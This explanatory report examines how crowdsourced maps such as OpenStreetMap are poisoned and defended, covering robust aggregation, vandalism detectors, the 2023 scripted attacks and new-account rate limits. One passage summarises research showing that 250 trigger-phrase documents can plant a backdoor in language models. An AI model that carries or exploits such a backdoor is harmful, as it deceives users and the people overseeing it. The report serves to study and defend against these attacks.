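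Honest variety also lowers the share of attackers that any method can tolerate. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, describe the variety with two numbers, G and B, such that

average squared difference among honest updates ≤ G² + B² × (length of the average honest update)²

A guarantee provably requires the attackers' share to be below 1 / (2 + B²), where B reflects how much honest contributors can differ. This limit is the familiar one half when B is 0, one third when B is 1, and one sixth when B is 2. If nothing limits how much honest contributors differ, no guarantee is possible. An operator can't simply measure B from the updates it receives, since some of them may be forged.

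### Backdoors

Attackers may want the model to perform badly in general, or they may plant a backdoor that makes it respond incorrectly to one chosen trigger. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a backdoored vision model as behaving normally until the trigger appears. For example, a network might read every sign correctly except those with a certain sticker. Ordinary accuracy tests wouldn't reveal this unless the test pictures included the sticker.

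Honest contributors have no reason to supply pictures of a sticker that the attacker invented, so all such pictures come from the attacker and no honest data contradicts the false response. The proofs offer little help either, because they only limit how far the combined update can be from the average of the honest updates, and a small difference may be enough to plant a backdoor. Karimireddy and colleagues leave backdoors out of their analysis and call them an open problem.

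*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) shows that an attacker may need only a tiny share of a language model's training data. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to make the models produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not. Training on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest models didn't protect the largest, for which the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

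For shared maps, the study by Souly and colleagues implies only that a small share of the data can have a large effect. They studied language models and only a few simple behaviours, and didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that companies carry out before release. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German slowly weakened during further training on clean text. The training pooled all the documents, so the study doesn't show how well the median or Krum would have worked. Nobody knows whether a mapping network would need 250 false pictures to be poisoned, or far more or fewer.

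### Experiments with vehicles and traffic

Recent tests closer to mapping give mixed results. In *An Empirical Analysis of Secure Federated Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Applications*, Mia and Amini (2025) trained a network to recognise traffic lights using the LISA dataset, drawn from road video. They divided the data unevenly among 20 simulated vehicles, made five of them malicious and recorded accuracy after 200 rounds. The table shows results for some of the 14 rules and seven attacks they tested. The "Krum attack" was designed to target Krum, and the scaling attack plants a backdoor and multiplies the attackers' updates to give them more weight.

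| Rule | No attack | Flipped labels | Krum attack | Scaling attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.74% | 99.65% | 99.80% | 51.30% |
| Median | 99.17% | 99.39% | 98.92% | 98.99% |
| Trimmed mean | 99.45% | 99.67% | 99.02% | 99.44% |
| Krum | 98.38% | 98.61% | 84.31% | 98.64% |
| FoolsGold | 51.20% | 51.20% | 45.88% | 97.16% |

The median and trimmed mean clearly helped against the scaling attack. Plain averaging never lost more than 1.8 percentage points against the other six attacks, so they did too little damage to show how much a defence helps. FoolsGold, which reduces the weight of contributors whose updates resemble one another, failed even without an attack. Honest cars that see similar traffic lights probably send similar updates too.

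Mia and Amini report overall accuracy, not how often the trigger worked, so the 99.44% for the trimmed mean doesn't show that it removed the backdoor. The 51.30% for averaging is odd for an attack that should leave ordinary behaviour intact. Almost the same figure recurs in several failed runs, which suggests that the network was giving nearly every picture the same label. The attack seems to have broken the model, which an operator would notice at once.

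One rule in the study, FLTrust, doesn't rely on a majority of contributors. The server computes its own update and gives more weight to contributors whose updates point in a similar direction. Accuracy with FLTrust stayed between 98.18% and 98.71% under all seven attacks. A map operator could base the server's update on data from its survey cars, but this would help only with the kinds of road those cars had covered.

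A good result against one attack may not carry over to another task. FLAME groups updates by direction, shortens the long ones and adds noise. It kept accuracy above 99% throughout Mia and Amini's study. *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested it on driving agents that learn by trial and error, and under one attack only 10.24% of runs with FLAME avoided a collision. The paper's own defence did better, but attackers had no chance to redesign their methods around it. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* describes attackers who do adapt in this way, optimising their updates to get past particular rules, for instance by keeping each change small enough to look like honest variation.

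There is less evidence on mapping and traffic. *Data Poisoning Attacks in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, a survey by Wang, Wang and Ban, found few studies of attacks on federated learning in transport, and only one study that assessed the overall risk of data poisoning by combining likelihood and impact. The survey also counts false live readings as poisoning, because they can mislead even a model trained on clean data.

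*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* (2026) tests such live attacks on models that predict traffic from networks of road sensors. The attacker targets one corridor, so the paper reports the forecast error there separately and uses the average error over the whole network to gauge how well the attack stays hidden. The two figures can differ greatly. If false readings made the forecast 30 mph too slow at five of the 325 sensors in PEMS-BAY, one of the datasets, and left the rest unchanged, the network-wide average error would rise by less than 0.5 mph, and an operator that monitored only that average would miss the false jam.

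Attacks did more damage on another dataset, where sensors had fewer neighbours that could contradict a false reading. If false readings look like a plausible jam, any defence that rejects them will also reject some real jams, and more training can't change that.

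## Can software pick out bad edits before they spread?

An OpenStreetMap edit leaves more evidence than a traffic reading does. The database keeps the object's earlier versions, the account that made the change, the editing program and usually a comment, so software can judge how somebody made an edit as well as what it changed. Detectors look at:

- the object, such as whether it is a major road, how many people have edited it, and whether it overlaps something implausible, like a building in a lake;
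- the edit, including how many objects the contributor created, changed or deleted, over how wide an area, and whether a name changed;
- the contributor's history, meaning the age of the account, its past edits and any blocks.

OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Vandalism detection* lists many such signs and warns that none of them means anything alone. A new account that deletes forty buildings may belong to a vandal or to someone who lives beside a demolition site. Some signs are also easy to fake, such as a long, sensible comment or an aerial photograph named as the source. A two-year editing history is harder to fake, because an attacker has to edit for two years or take over somebody else's account.

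### Fixed rules

Wille Marcel wrote OSMCha, the OpenStreetMap Changeset Analyzer, in 2015, and the OpenStreetMap Wiki lists a release as recent as August 2025. OSMCha marks changesets as suspicious if they match a rule, and volunteers then inspect them. The edits are already in the database by then, so OSMCha can help get a false edit removed sooner but can't keep it out.

Seto (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Analysis of OpenStreetMap Editing Activities in Japan Using the OSMCha*, counted 60 rules. Some look at shapes and tags, for instance at lines that cross where they probably shouldn't. Others look at the size of the edit, the contributor or the kind of object:

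| Rule | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| New mapper | Fewer than five edits, or fewer than five days of mapping |
| Mass deletion | More than 1,000 deleted objects |
| Possible import | New objects make up more than 70% of the edits |
| Suspect word | A comment containing a word such as "import", "google" or "pokemon" |
| Multiple blocks | An account that OpenStreetMap has blocked several times |

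Seto collected all 740,038 changesets that OSMCha recorded in Japan from 2022 to 2025. OSMCha flagged 34.39% of them. The most common reason was the new-mapper rule, at 24.4% of all reasons given, followed by the rule for crossing lines. Another common reason was that contributors had asked for a review, which happened 8,600 times in 2025.

The share of flagged changesets varied greatly with how people mapped. It was 41.25% for iD, a browser-based editor, and 4.0% for StreetComplete, a phone app for small additions made on the spot. Among the 15 most active contributors, it ranged from 0.9% to 96.5%. The contributor at 96.5% appears to be an account created only for importing data, and the imported data may all be correct.

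After the Noto Peninsula earthquake in January 2024, many volunteers helped map the damaged coast. Over two months, OSMCha flagged 13,633 of about 30,000 changesets, and more than 7,000 triggered the new-mapper rule. A rule that treats new mappers as suspicious will fire most when a disaster brings in new volunteers, which is also when their edits are most needed.

The share of flagged changesets fell from 40.7% in 2022 and 2023 to 28.8% in 2025, but Seto attributes this mainly to rule changes. Two rules that later disappeared, for invalid tag changes and altered major roads, fired 21,984 times in 2023, when Japan had about 172,000 changesets. If no other rule had caught those changesets, dropping the two rules would have lowered the rate by almost 13 percentage points, slightly more than the actual decline.

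Seto didn't check the flags against real errors and left the changesets that reviewers had labelled harmful for future work, so the 34% is not an error rate. If Japan had bad changesets at the rates Mapbox reported worldwide (0.2% vandalism and 2% low quality) and OSMCha caught them all, only about 6% of its flags would be right.

### False alarms when bad edits are rare

Because bad edits are rare, even a much more accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms, just as a single car's report of a changed road is usually wrong. Suppose 1% of edits are bad, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of good ones. Among 10,000 edits, it flags 90 bad ones and 495 good ones, so only about 15% of its flags are correct.

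The table applies the same detector to the 30,000 changesets a day that Mapbox counted.

| Share of changesets that are bad | Bad ones flagged | Good ones flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,700 | 1,350 | 67% |
| 1% | 270 | 1,485 | 15% |
| 0.2% | 54 | 1,497 | 3.5% |

Nearly all changesets are good in both of the last two rows, so the number of false alarms hardly changes between them. A detector that looks only for deliberate vandalism will therefore have a lower share of correct flags than one that looks for any kind of mistake, even if it is equally good at its task.

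Volunteers couldn't keep up with this many flags at their recent pace. Development Seed (2024), a mapping software company, reports that people had used OSMCha for more than 58,000 quality checks in the previous twelve months, or about 160 a day. If 1% of changesets were bad, the detector would flag eleven times that many for review. Several volunteers also sometimes review the same suspicious edit, and Neis called for tools to prevent this.

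The flags would still help these volunteers a lot. If they checked 160 changesets at random, they would find one or two bad ones, but 160 flagged changesets would contain about 25. Reviewers could find more by starting with the changesets that the detector rates as most suspicious, or with those that would do the most harm if they were false. But they would have to stay alert through five or six good edits for every bad one. A person who has just approved fifty strange but genuine place names may well approve a false one. In the 2018 renaming of New York, a human reviewer let the edit through after software had flagged it.

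Automatic blocking needs a far more accurate detector, because nobody corrects the false alarms. In the 1% example, the detector wrongly flags one good edit in 20, so the operator would reject five or six good edits for every bad one. For 95% of blocked edits to be bad, the detector could wrongly flag only about one good edit in 2,100 while still catching 90% of the bad ones. If it relied on account age, most of the wrongly blocked edits would come from newcomers.

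### Training on invented vandalism

Researchers can train software on examples of good and bad edits, so that it learns how to combine the signs without hand-written rules. For years researchers had no public collection of real vandalism to train on, so the developers of OSMWatchman, a 2020 classifier, made their own.

The developers chose four places with good maps, two urban (Aubervilliers in France and Stuhr in Germany) and two rural (Lannilis in France and Heilsbronn in Germany). They added 178 vandalised buildings to copies of the data, which contained about 31,000 buildings. Some were oversized blocks on top of real buildings, some were plausible houses on empty land, and some had strange shapes. In other cases, the developers replaced a shop's name with dots or a smiley. They also invented the vandals, giving most the editing record of an untrustworthy newcomer and a few a better record.

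OSMWatchman uses a random forest, a large set of decision trees trained on different random parts of the data. Each tree applies a series of tests to a building, such as whether it is very elongated or stands in a forest, and the random forest combines the trees' results by vote. The table shows the share of vandalised buildings that the classifiers found.

| Trained on | Aubervilliers | Stuhr | Lannilis | Heilsbronn |
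|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aubervilliers | 100% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Stuhr | 36% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 97% | 98% | 0% | 0% |

The classifiers found nearly all the bad edits in the places they had learned from and none in the two rural areas. They classified at least 99% of genuine buildings correctly everywhere. Overall accuracy would be a useless measure, since a program that never flagged anything in Lannilis would classify 99.6% of the buildings correctly.

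Even the results in the training areas may overstate how well the classifier works. The developers set aside 20% of the data for testing, which is about 14 vandalised buildings in Aubervilliers. A score of 97% is impossible on a test with 14 items, so that figure probably includes buildings the classifier had already seen in training.

The classifier fails elsewhere partly because ordinary buildings differ from place to place. Mappers in France often imported buildings from the land register in several small pieces, so tiny, oddly shaped buildings are normal there. When the developers applied the Aubervilliers classifier to the neighbouring town of Pantin, it wrongly flagged garden cabins because they stood under trees. It also flagged real buildings whose tags included a web address, because of the punctuation. The developers suggest training separate versions for different landscapes, but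 that would require examples of vandalism from each one.

### Training on past repairs

Two years later, Tempelmeier and Demidova (2022), in *Attention-Based Vandalism Detection in OpenStreetMap*, used real cases to train a neural network called Ovid. They searched the edit history from 2014 to 2019 for repairs whose comments mentioned vandalism. If the comment gave the number of the offending changeset, they labelled that changeset as vandalism. If the repair deleted an object that only one person had ever edited, they labelled the changesets in which that person had edited it. They left out unclear cases and added an equal number of randomly chosen changesets as good examples, for a total of 18,276 changesets.

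This method labels some kinds of vandalism more readily than others. It labels an invented pond as vandalism once somebody deletes it with the right comment, but it labels a false speed limit on an old road only if the repairer wrote down the changeset's number. As in the Pokémon study, the data omits false edits that nobody repaired, so the network learns to find the vandalism that volunteers already find. An attacker could also poison the detector by undoing honest edits and calling them vandalism. Tempelmeier and Demidova acknowledge that malicious repairs could produce wrong labels, but assume their data contains no such repairs.

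Ovid takes in features of the whole changeset, of the contributor and of each edit. A changeset can contain one obscene name among twenty harmless corrections, and a plain average would hide it. Ovid instead uses attention, a method of learning which items deserve the most weight. The network turns the changeset and contributor features into a list of numbers q, and each edit i into a list kᵢ of the same length d. The weight of edit i is

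weight(i) = exp( q·kᵢ / √d ) / Σⱼ exp( q·kⱼ / √d )

The product q·kᵢ is large when the two lists match in ways that proved informative during training. The network uses these weights to add up the edits' features, and does this several times in parallel with different learned settings. It passes the result to its final layers, which estimate whether the changeset is vandalism.

If a changeset has too many edits, Ovid ignores the individual edits and uses only the other features. The researchers tried limits of 10, 20 and 30 edits. Half of the changesets in their main dataset had ten or fewer edits, but an attacker could presumably hide a false edit from the part of the network that examines individual edits by adding enough harmless ones.

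They kept 20% of the examples for testing, with no contributor in both the training and test data. They also tested the detector on 2,018 changesets from another source. The community had identified about half of these by hand as vandalism, spam or forbidden imports. Precision is the share of flags that are right, and recall is the share of vandalism that the detector finds.

| Detector | Past repairs: precision / recall | Community's list: precision / recall |
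|---|---|---|
| OSMPatrol, fixed rules | 54% / 96% | 52% / 92% |
| OSMWatchman | 78% / 71% | 58% / 32% |
| WDVD, built for the database Wikidata | 82% / 65% | 75% / 47% |
| GloVe+CNN, which reads edits as sentences | 81% / 73% | 82% / 20% |
| Ovid | 80% / 83% | 70% / 71% |

Ovid had the best balance, and its results dropped less on the second dataset than those of the other learned detectors. OSMPatrol's precision was low partly because it checks edits one at a time, while the researchers counted a whole changeset as flagged if OSMPatrol flagged any edit in it. If a detector wrongly flagged 16% of edits and its mistakes were independent, it would flag 82% of good changesets with ten edits each.

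Half of the changesets in each test were vandalism, so random guessing would have a precision of about 50%. Ovid's figures from the first test imply that it wrongly flagged about 20% of good changesets. If only 1% of changesets were vandalism, its precision would fall from 80% to 4%.

Tempelmeier and Demidova suggest that Ovid could block edits automatically at a stricter setting, which reached 97% precision while finding 20% of the vandalism. But if 1% of changesets were vandalism, about three in four of the blocked changesets would be good, and at Mapbox's rate of 0.2%, about 94% would be. Tempelmeier and Demidova also suggest having people check what Ovid flags, which is more realistic.

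Removing the contributor's history hurt Ovid's performance more than any other single omission. Precision on past repairs fell to 67%, and the implied share of good changesets wrongly flagged doubled to about 42%. Ovid therefore depends heavily on the evidence that is hardest to fake, but it would also tend to miss poisoning by an established account and wrongly flag edits by honest beginners.

There is little public evidence of how such classifiers perform in daily use. No trial of Ovid on live edits seems to have been published. The code of Gabbar, a learned detector from Mapbox, hasn't changed since October 2019, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software.

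### Profiles of contributors

*Introducing OpenStreetMap user embeddings* (Li and Anderson, 2021) describes a learned detector that Facebook put into use. Its model uses more detail about contributors' habits than a count of their past edits. Li and Anderson borrowed a technique from language software that gives each word a list of numbers, so that words found near each other have similar lists. They used sequences of mappers instead of sentences. About 2 billion sequences listed, in order, the people who had edited the same object, and another 30 million grouped people who edited similar things at similar times with similar tools.

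The resulting profiles gave the detector two new signals: which group of mappers a contributor most resembles, and how closely the contributor resembles the last five people who edited the object. The second signal is based on the idea that similar people tend to edit the same objects. If only local mappers have edited a village school and a very different kind of contributor renames it, the change is worth checking.

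The profiles raised the model's AUC, the ranking measure that Wang and colleagues used for SybilRank, by a relative 1.3%. That is a small gain, such as a rise from 0.900 to 0.912. The team collected possible vandalism from OSMCha and checked it by hand, so the test didn't include any vandalism that OSMCha had missed.

An attacker might also exploit the profiles by using several accounts to edit the same objects until the accounts resembled one another, much as colluders earn weight in truth discovery by agreeing. But that resemblance could expose the attacker. When Li and Anderson linked mappers with very similar profiles, they found a cluster of Amazon employees whom nobody had previously identified as such. A group of Sybil identities might show up the same way, although the Amazon mappers were doing nothing wrong.

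### Roads drawn by software

Companies and laboratories now map roads and buildings automatically from satellite images, and human mappers check and correct the results before adding them to OpenStreetMap. In 2025, Andorful, Herfort and colleagues examined whether software could recognise these AI-assisted roads afterwards. HeiGIT, the institute behind the study, reports in its summary, *New Paper “Transparency and Trust in Collaborative Mapping”*, that detection worked best on purely human or purely machine-made data. Accuracy fell on real edits, which mix the two, but HeiGIT doesn't give the size of the drop.

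Later editing makes machine-generated roads harder to recognise because it removes traces of how they were made. A mapper may straighten a bend, join the road to its neighbour and add a name, leaving a road with features of both machine and human work. Data on when edits were made improved detection, but timing patterns change quickly, so a detector trained on one year's roads may not work on the next year's.

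Whether a road was drawn by software or by hand is weak evidence about whether it exists, because software can draw real roads and a poisoner can draw false ones by hand. Origin is more useful for finding correlated errors. If one version of a model mislabels dry streams as tracks, mappers in many countries may accept the same error, and an operator who knows which roads came from that version can recheck them all. Andorful and colleagues recommend better tagging for this kind of transparency. That would help with honest contributors, but a poisoner has no reason to tag a false road correctly.

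In Japan, the share of flagged changesets made with RapiD, an editor that suggests AI-drawn features, fell from 59.11% in 2023 to 15.97% in 2025. Seto takes this as a sign that mappers had become more careful with the suggestions. The rules also changed in 2024, so part of the drop may not reflect a change in the quality of the road edits.

### Filtered copies of the map

A company that uses OpenStreetMap can choose which edits to accept into its own copy. Mapbox told the project's 2018 conference that it had tried relying on algorithms alone, watching new users and keeping blacklists, but that no single approach caught every kind of vandalism. It then combined software with paid reviewers. The system compared each day's map with the previous day's and grouped the differences, which reduced 2 million altered features to about 80,000 changes. Software checked names for profanity in 100 languages,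 estimated how likely each label was to be a place name and each outline to be a building, and looked for drastic changes to long-stable objects.

Each day, reviewers checked all 80,000 changes, flagged between 1,000 and 2,000, and fixed more than 200 defects. That is one fix for every five to ten flags, but the other flags weren't necessarily false alarms, because OpenStreetMap volunteers fixed many problems themselves. Mapbox also publicly shared the harmful edits it found so that volunteers could repair the original OpenStreetMap data.

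In March 2020, Facebook released a checked copy called Daylight. Facebook's *Announcing Daylight Map Distribution* promised to include only edits that its teams had validated as free of vandalism and unintentional errors. More than a year later, Yunzhi (2021), in *Map Validation at Facebook*, reported what the company had corrected:

| Kind of problem | Corrections |
|---|---|
| Vandalised names | More than 360 |
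| Profane names | 16 |
| Broken relations (groups of linked objects) | More than 4,100 |
| Other errors found by a tool called Atlas Checks | More than 122,000 features |

Most of this work concerned honest errors, such as a road that crosses a river without a bridge. The vandalism checks focused on names because the company was worried about vandalism in the labels on its pages, as Facebook's *OSM Name Vandalism Corpus Released* (2021) explains. A false one-way restriction would not show up in those labels. Yunzhi's figures also don't include the bad edits that Facebook missed, so they can't show how clean Daylight was.

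A long exchange under Yunzhi's post shows how much work it can take to check one flag. Facebook had removed the name "Pikachu Pass" from a road because it contained a Pokémon term. A local mapper objected that Pikachu is also a surname and that the name might be genuine, then drove out and spoke to the landowner. The road did not exist; a student had mapped an old strip where tractors used to turn, and nobody knew where the name came from. The detector had flagged a real error, but Facebook's correction removed only the name and left the nonexistent road on the map.

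A company that sends its corrections back to OpenStreetMap can reintroduce an error that volunteers have already fixed. A commenter pointed to an edit in which Facebook seemed to have accidentally restored a fake name, perhaps because it was comparing the map with an outdated copy.

Using older data doesn't by itself keep out bad edits. Overture Maps Foundation is a joint project of companies including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Its *2026-06-17 release notes* (2026) give 6 June as the cut-off date for the OpenStreetMap data in its map of administrative areas. Without filtering, such a release would lack the repairs that volunteers made in the following eleven days.

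To benefit from waiting, a company has to hold each edit for a while and drop it if somebody undoes it in the meantime. Juhász and colleagues found that only 16.5% of the features vandalised by Pokémon players stayed on the map for more than a week, so a one-week wait would have kept out more than 80% of them. The company also has to let repairs through at once. If repairs wait a week too, a false edit that gets past the first week stays in the company's copy as long as it did in the original map.

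Holding edits also delays true changes by a week. Errors in held edits may take longer to repair, because the company's customers can't report an error they haven't seen.

A sudden large change can also be legitimate. The same Overture release lost many of its localities in Czechia and Slovakia because the OpenStreetMap community had updated the tags on boundaries there. A filter that looks for drastic changes to stable objects might have held back that update until someone familiar with the local tagging approved it.

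## What do limits on new accounts achieve, and whom do they block?

A company can hold edits back from its own copy of OpenStreetMap, but the project's database accepts them immediately. One way to protect that database is to limit how much a new account can change. The limit keeps damage small until somebody notices it, without anyone having to judge whether an edit is true. OpenStreetMap introduced such a limit in November 2023, after vandals began editing with scripts.

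### Scripted vandalism in 2023

In the summer of 2023, OpenStreetMap's Data Working Group, a small group of volunteers who handle problems such as vandalism, dealt with a wave of edits that deleted Russian names or replaced them with other text. According to the OpenStreetMap Foundation's *DWG Activity Report Q3 2023*, the vandals seemed to be creating accounts automatically, and they made most of the edits with scripts. They usually deleted their accounts afterwards to make the edits harder to undo.

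Israel, which was then bombing Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October, was the next major target. On 20 October, two members of a Telegram group for Israeli mappers reported offensive comments on their recent edits, and one of them noticed that the commenter was also deleting and distorting data. By the next day the group had found three newly registered accounts doing this on a large scale, with political slogans in their changeset comments. Grinberger and Minghini (2024) reconstruct these events in *What happens when VGI is threatened?*, using messages from the group and from OpenStreetMap's forums. (VGI, or volunteered geographic information, is the academic term for data like OpenStreetMap's.)

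The Data Working Group banned the accounts, but new ones replaced them over the following days and made tens of thousands of similar edits. One user retaliated by "annexing" part of the Gaza Strip on the map. Most of the data for Tel Aviv disappeared. The damage reached Crete, Cyprus and Turkey because the scripts distorted random objects that crossed Israel, including coastlines that continue far beyond it.

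*Limit number of edits per user and day* (zstadler, 2023) describes a single new account that uploaded 99 changesets in just under three hours on 21 October. They changed 216,722 nodes (points), 426 ways (lines made of nodes) and 288 relations. That is more than 70,000 objects an hour, and the account changed many of them several times.

### Why the damage was hard to undo

Undoing one bad edit is easy, because software can just restore the object's previous version. This goes wrong when several vandals have edited the same object. Suppose two of them change a street's name, and a well-meaning volunteer then reverts the latest changeset:

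| Version | Who made it | Name of the street |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Local mapper | Harbour Street |
| 2 | Vandal A | None |
| 3 | Vandal B | An insult |
| 4 | Volunteer, reverting vandal B | None |

The volunteer has restored vandal A's edit. Version 4 also comes from an honest account, so a search for objects last edited by a vandal no longer finds this street.

A better method starts with a list of vandal accounts and restores each object to the version before any of them edited it. For the street in the table, a script would also have to undo the volunteer's edit, and on another street that might discard a genuine correction. The list also has to be complete. For one road in Israel, it included 16 accounts but still missed one that had briefly deleted the road.

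A road's shape comes from its nodes, so a vandal can wreck the road by moving them, without editing the road itself. Restoring an earlier version of the road then changes nothing, and somebody has to put each node back. One volunteer restored four deleted nodes in the wrong place and later had to find and move them.

The Data Working Group got better scripts during the attack, and the OpenStreetMap Foundation's *DWG Activity Report Q4 2023* credits the scripts with a much faster and cleaner response in the later stages. But in late October, a mapper following the work still estimated that undoing one vandal's hour of edits took about a day. At that rate, more than an hour of vandalism a day creates a backlog.

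### The limit

Developers had been discussing a limit for months. An August comment in *Limit number of edits per user and day* covered stricter limits for new accounts, exemptions for some users and limits for each IP address. Progress was slow partly because the Foundation employed nobody to develop the website's code. Volunteers wrote all of it, and somebody qualified had to review each change, according to the forum thread *How about limit new accounts?*

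The attack on Israel gave the proposal new support, and the limit followed in November. Grinberger and Minghini recount that a member of the Data Working Group pointed the Israeli mappers to the forum discussion, and some of them then argued for a limit there and among the developers.

It allowed a new account 1,000 edits an hour on its first day, rising to 100,000 an hour over its first week, as HeiGIT's *Analyzing the Changesets of OSM Newcomers* explains. The rule in the website's code, OpenStreetMap's *db/structure.sql*, makes the limit grow with the square of the time since the contributor's first edit:

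edits allowed per hour = 100,000 × (days since first edit / 7)²

The allowance for an ordinary account that nobody has reported is always between 1,000 and 100,000. It stays at 1,000 for almost 17 hours, then reaches about 2,000 after one day, 18,000 after three days and 51,000 after five.

Under this rule, the account that zstadler described could have made about 3,000 changes in its three hours, less than 1.5% of the number of objects it actually touched. To do the same damage in the same time, the vandal would have needed more than 70 new accounts. The limit therefore depends on other defences to make it hard to create accounts in bulk.

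Each unresolved report against an account halves its limit, down to a minimum of 100 edits an hour, so four reports reduce a new account to that minimum. Other mappers can therefore slow a vandal before the Data Working Group responds, but they could also slow an honest mapper. During the attacks on Russian names, the group received invalid complaints about people helping to repair the damage.

An August 2026 copy of *config/settings.yml*, from the public code for OpenStreetMap's website, has the same defaults of 1,000 and 100,000 edits and seven days, though the live server may use different values. The file allows importers a million edits an hour. Anyone planning a large import can ask the Data Working Group for importer status, according to the OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Rate limiting*.

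According to the OpenStreetMap Wiki, the developers added the ability to limit the geographic size of a changeset in June 2024. By default, the limit starts at 30 million units and can rise to 5.4 billion over 28 days. In ten-millionths of a degree, the larger number equals 360 plus 180 degrees, the width plus the height of the whole world. This suggests that the limit applies to the width plus the height of the changeset's area. If so, a newcomer's changeset can cover 1.5 degrees in each direction, or about 165 kilometres from north to south. This would stop a newcomer from changing objects in both Israel and Crete in one changeset, but not from vandalising the map of a single city.

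### Testing the limit on earlier edits

HeiGIT tested the limit on edits made before it existed, from 1 January to 22 October 2023. In that time 132,423 people made their first edit, and 5,095 of them made more than 1,000 edits on their first day. The limit would have affected the 3,304 of those who made that many within a single hour, or 2.5% of all new contributors.

HeiGIT compared the newcomers whom the limit would have affected with the 895 users whom the Data Working Group had blocked for confirmed vandalism in the same period. Only 294 users were in both groups, which is about 9% of the affected newcomers and about a third of the blocked users.

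Some of the 895 were established contributors, whom a limit on newcomers isn't meant to stop. The 9% is also less bad than it looks, because the affected group contained at least 13 times the usual share of blocked vandals. Even if all 895 had been newcomers, they would have made up only 0.7% of new contributors. The affected group may also have included vandals nobody reported, since the Data Working Group mostly acts on reports. Still, most of the people the limit would have stopped had probably done nothing wrong.

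In February 2024, HeiGIT added an analysis of deleted accounts, which changed the picture. The table shows how many users in each group the limit would have affected, and how many changesets:

| Group | Users | Changesets | Changesets per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone affected | 3,304 | 58,193 | 18 |
| Accounts since deleted | 134 | 39,978 | 298 |
| Humanitarian mappers | 1,904 | 9,462 | 5 |

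Deleted accounts made up 4% of the affected users but 69% of the affected changesets. If all of these accounts belonged to vandals, the limit would have blocked mostly vandalism, even though most of the people blocked were honest. The number of changesets is a better guide to how much repair work the limit would have saved, while the number of users shows how many newcomers would have had a bad experience. Neither measures the damage exactly, since a changeset can move one bench or a thousand nodes.

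The deleted accounts probably included many vandals. They averaged 298 changesets each, which suggests scripts, and the Data Working Group had seen scripted accounts delete themselves that summer. But OpenStreetMap's public list of deleted accounts gives only user numbers, without dates or reasons. Administrators delete some accounts for destructive mapping and others in spam clean-ups. One spam clean-up helped reduce the number of registered users from 10.5 million to about 9.85 million, according to the OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Chairperson's report* (2024). People can also delete their own accounts for private reasons. HeiGIT would prefer administrators to block vandals rather than delete their accounts, because researchers can study a list of blocked users.

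The humanitarian mappers were easier to identify because their changesets carried a hashtag from the Tasking Manager, a website that divides an area into small squares for volunteers to map. They made up 58% of everyone affected. Many take part in mapathons, where people trace buildings from aerial images for one to three hours, often in areas at risk of disaster. Newcomers typically create an account at the event and get 15 to 60 minutes of training. After that, someone who draws quickly may reach 1,000 edits in an hour.

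A limit of 1,000 edits is enough for only 200 square buildings, because each consists of four nodes and one way and so counts as five edits. A round hut drawn with 16 nodes counts as 17 edits, so the same limit allows only 58 of them.

Raising the limit to 2,000 edits an hour would have reduced the number of affected humanitarian mappers from 1,904 to 312. HeiGIT found that this limit would still have caught a high proportion of the changesets from deleted accounts. A limit of 5,000 would have reduced the total number of affected newcomers from 3,304 to 352 and still blocked about half of the changesets, but it would have missed a relatively large number from deleted accounts. HeiGIT recommended a limit of 2,000 or 2,500.

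A higher limit also lets each vandal make more changes. In three hours, the account of 21 October could have made 6,000 changes at a limit of 2,000 an hour, or 15,000 at a limit of 5,000. Even 15,000 is less than 7% of the objects it actually touched. For a single account working at that speed, having a limit therefore matters much more than which of these limits is chosen. The choice matters more when an attacker has many accounts, because doubling the limit halves the number of accounts needed.

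HeiGIT also suggested stricter limits in certain regions, since most affected changesets came from very few countries. Ukraine stood out at every limit. Regional limits would not have affected mapathons elsewhere, but a list of regions based on past attacks protects a new target only after the first attack there. Before October 2023, the list might well have left out Israel.

The test assumes that people would have edited the same way with the limit in place. A mapathon volunteer could have waited and uploaded the rest later, and a vandal could have slowed the script down or opened more accounts. The true effect on both groups could therefore be smaller than in HeiGIT's figures.

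### Veterans and newcomers

Experienced mappers in Israel wanted protection for work that had taken them years. In *Limit number of edits per user and day*, Harel M (2023) reported that some of them were unsure whether to continue, while volunteers were still repairing the damage on 1 November. He thought keeping these mappers was more important than avoiding inconvenience to beginners, who map less well. He also questioned whether a real newcomer would make 10,000 changes in a first session, since his own uploads contained 20 to 50.

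That is a serious argument, because these veterans also notice and repair false edits. If they leave, errors stay on the map longer and the next attack does more damage. But nobody seems to have measured how many mappers left after the attack, or how many stayed because of the limit.

Missing Maps, a humanitarian mapping project, complained on behalf of itself and its member organisation Médecins Sans Frontières that the limit had also stopped mapathon volunteers from saving good work. It had disrupted at least five mapathons in South Korea, Czechia and Spain. At a secondary school, every new mapper reached the limit. Another group, mapping circular buildings in West Darfur, a war zone in Sudan, ran out of edits very quickly. The organisers feared that frustrated volunteers wouldn't come back.

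Missing Maps proposed doubling or tripling the limit, setting a separate limit on deletions, or exempting JOSM, an advanced editing program that experienced mappers teach at some events. A reply in *The new rate limiting prevents participants to Missing Maps mapathons from saving* objected that vandals can use JOSM too and don't only delete objects. Some had put insults into thousands of names, and others had removed names from more than 400,000 objects. Removing a name counts as a modification in the database, so a limit on deleted objects wouldn't have stopped it.

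zstadler's suggestion might have satisfied both sides better. He proposed lower limits for changing or deleting existing data and higher ones for adding new data, which is easier to revert. Changing one existing object might count as much as adding ten new ones. Volunteers at a mapathon mostly add buildings where there were none, while the vandals in Israel mostly changed and deleted what was already there. A vandal could still fill the map with invented buildings, but removing them would be simpler than untangling several versions of a real road.

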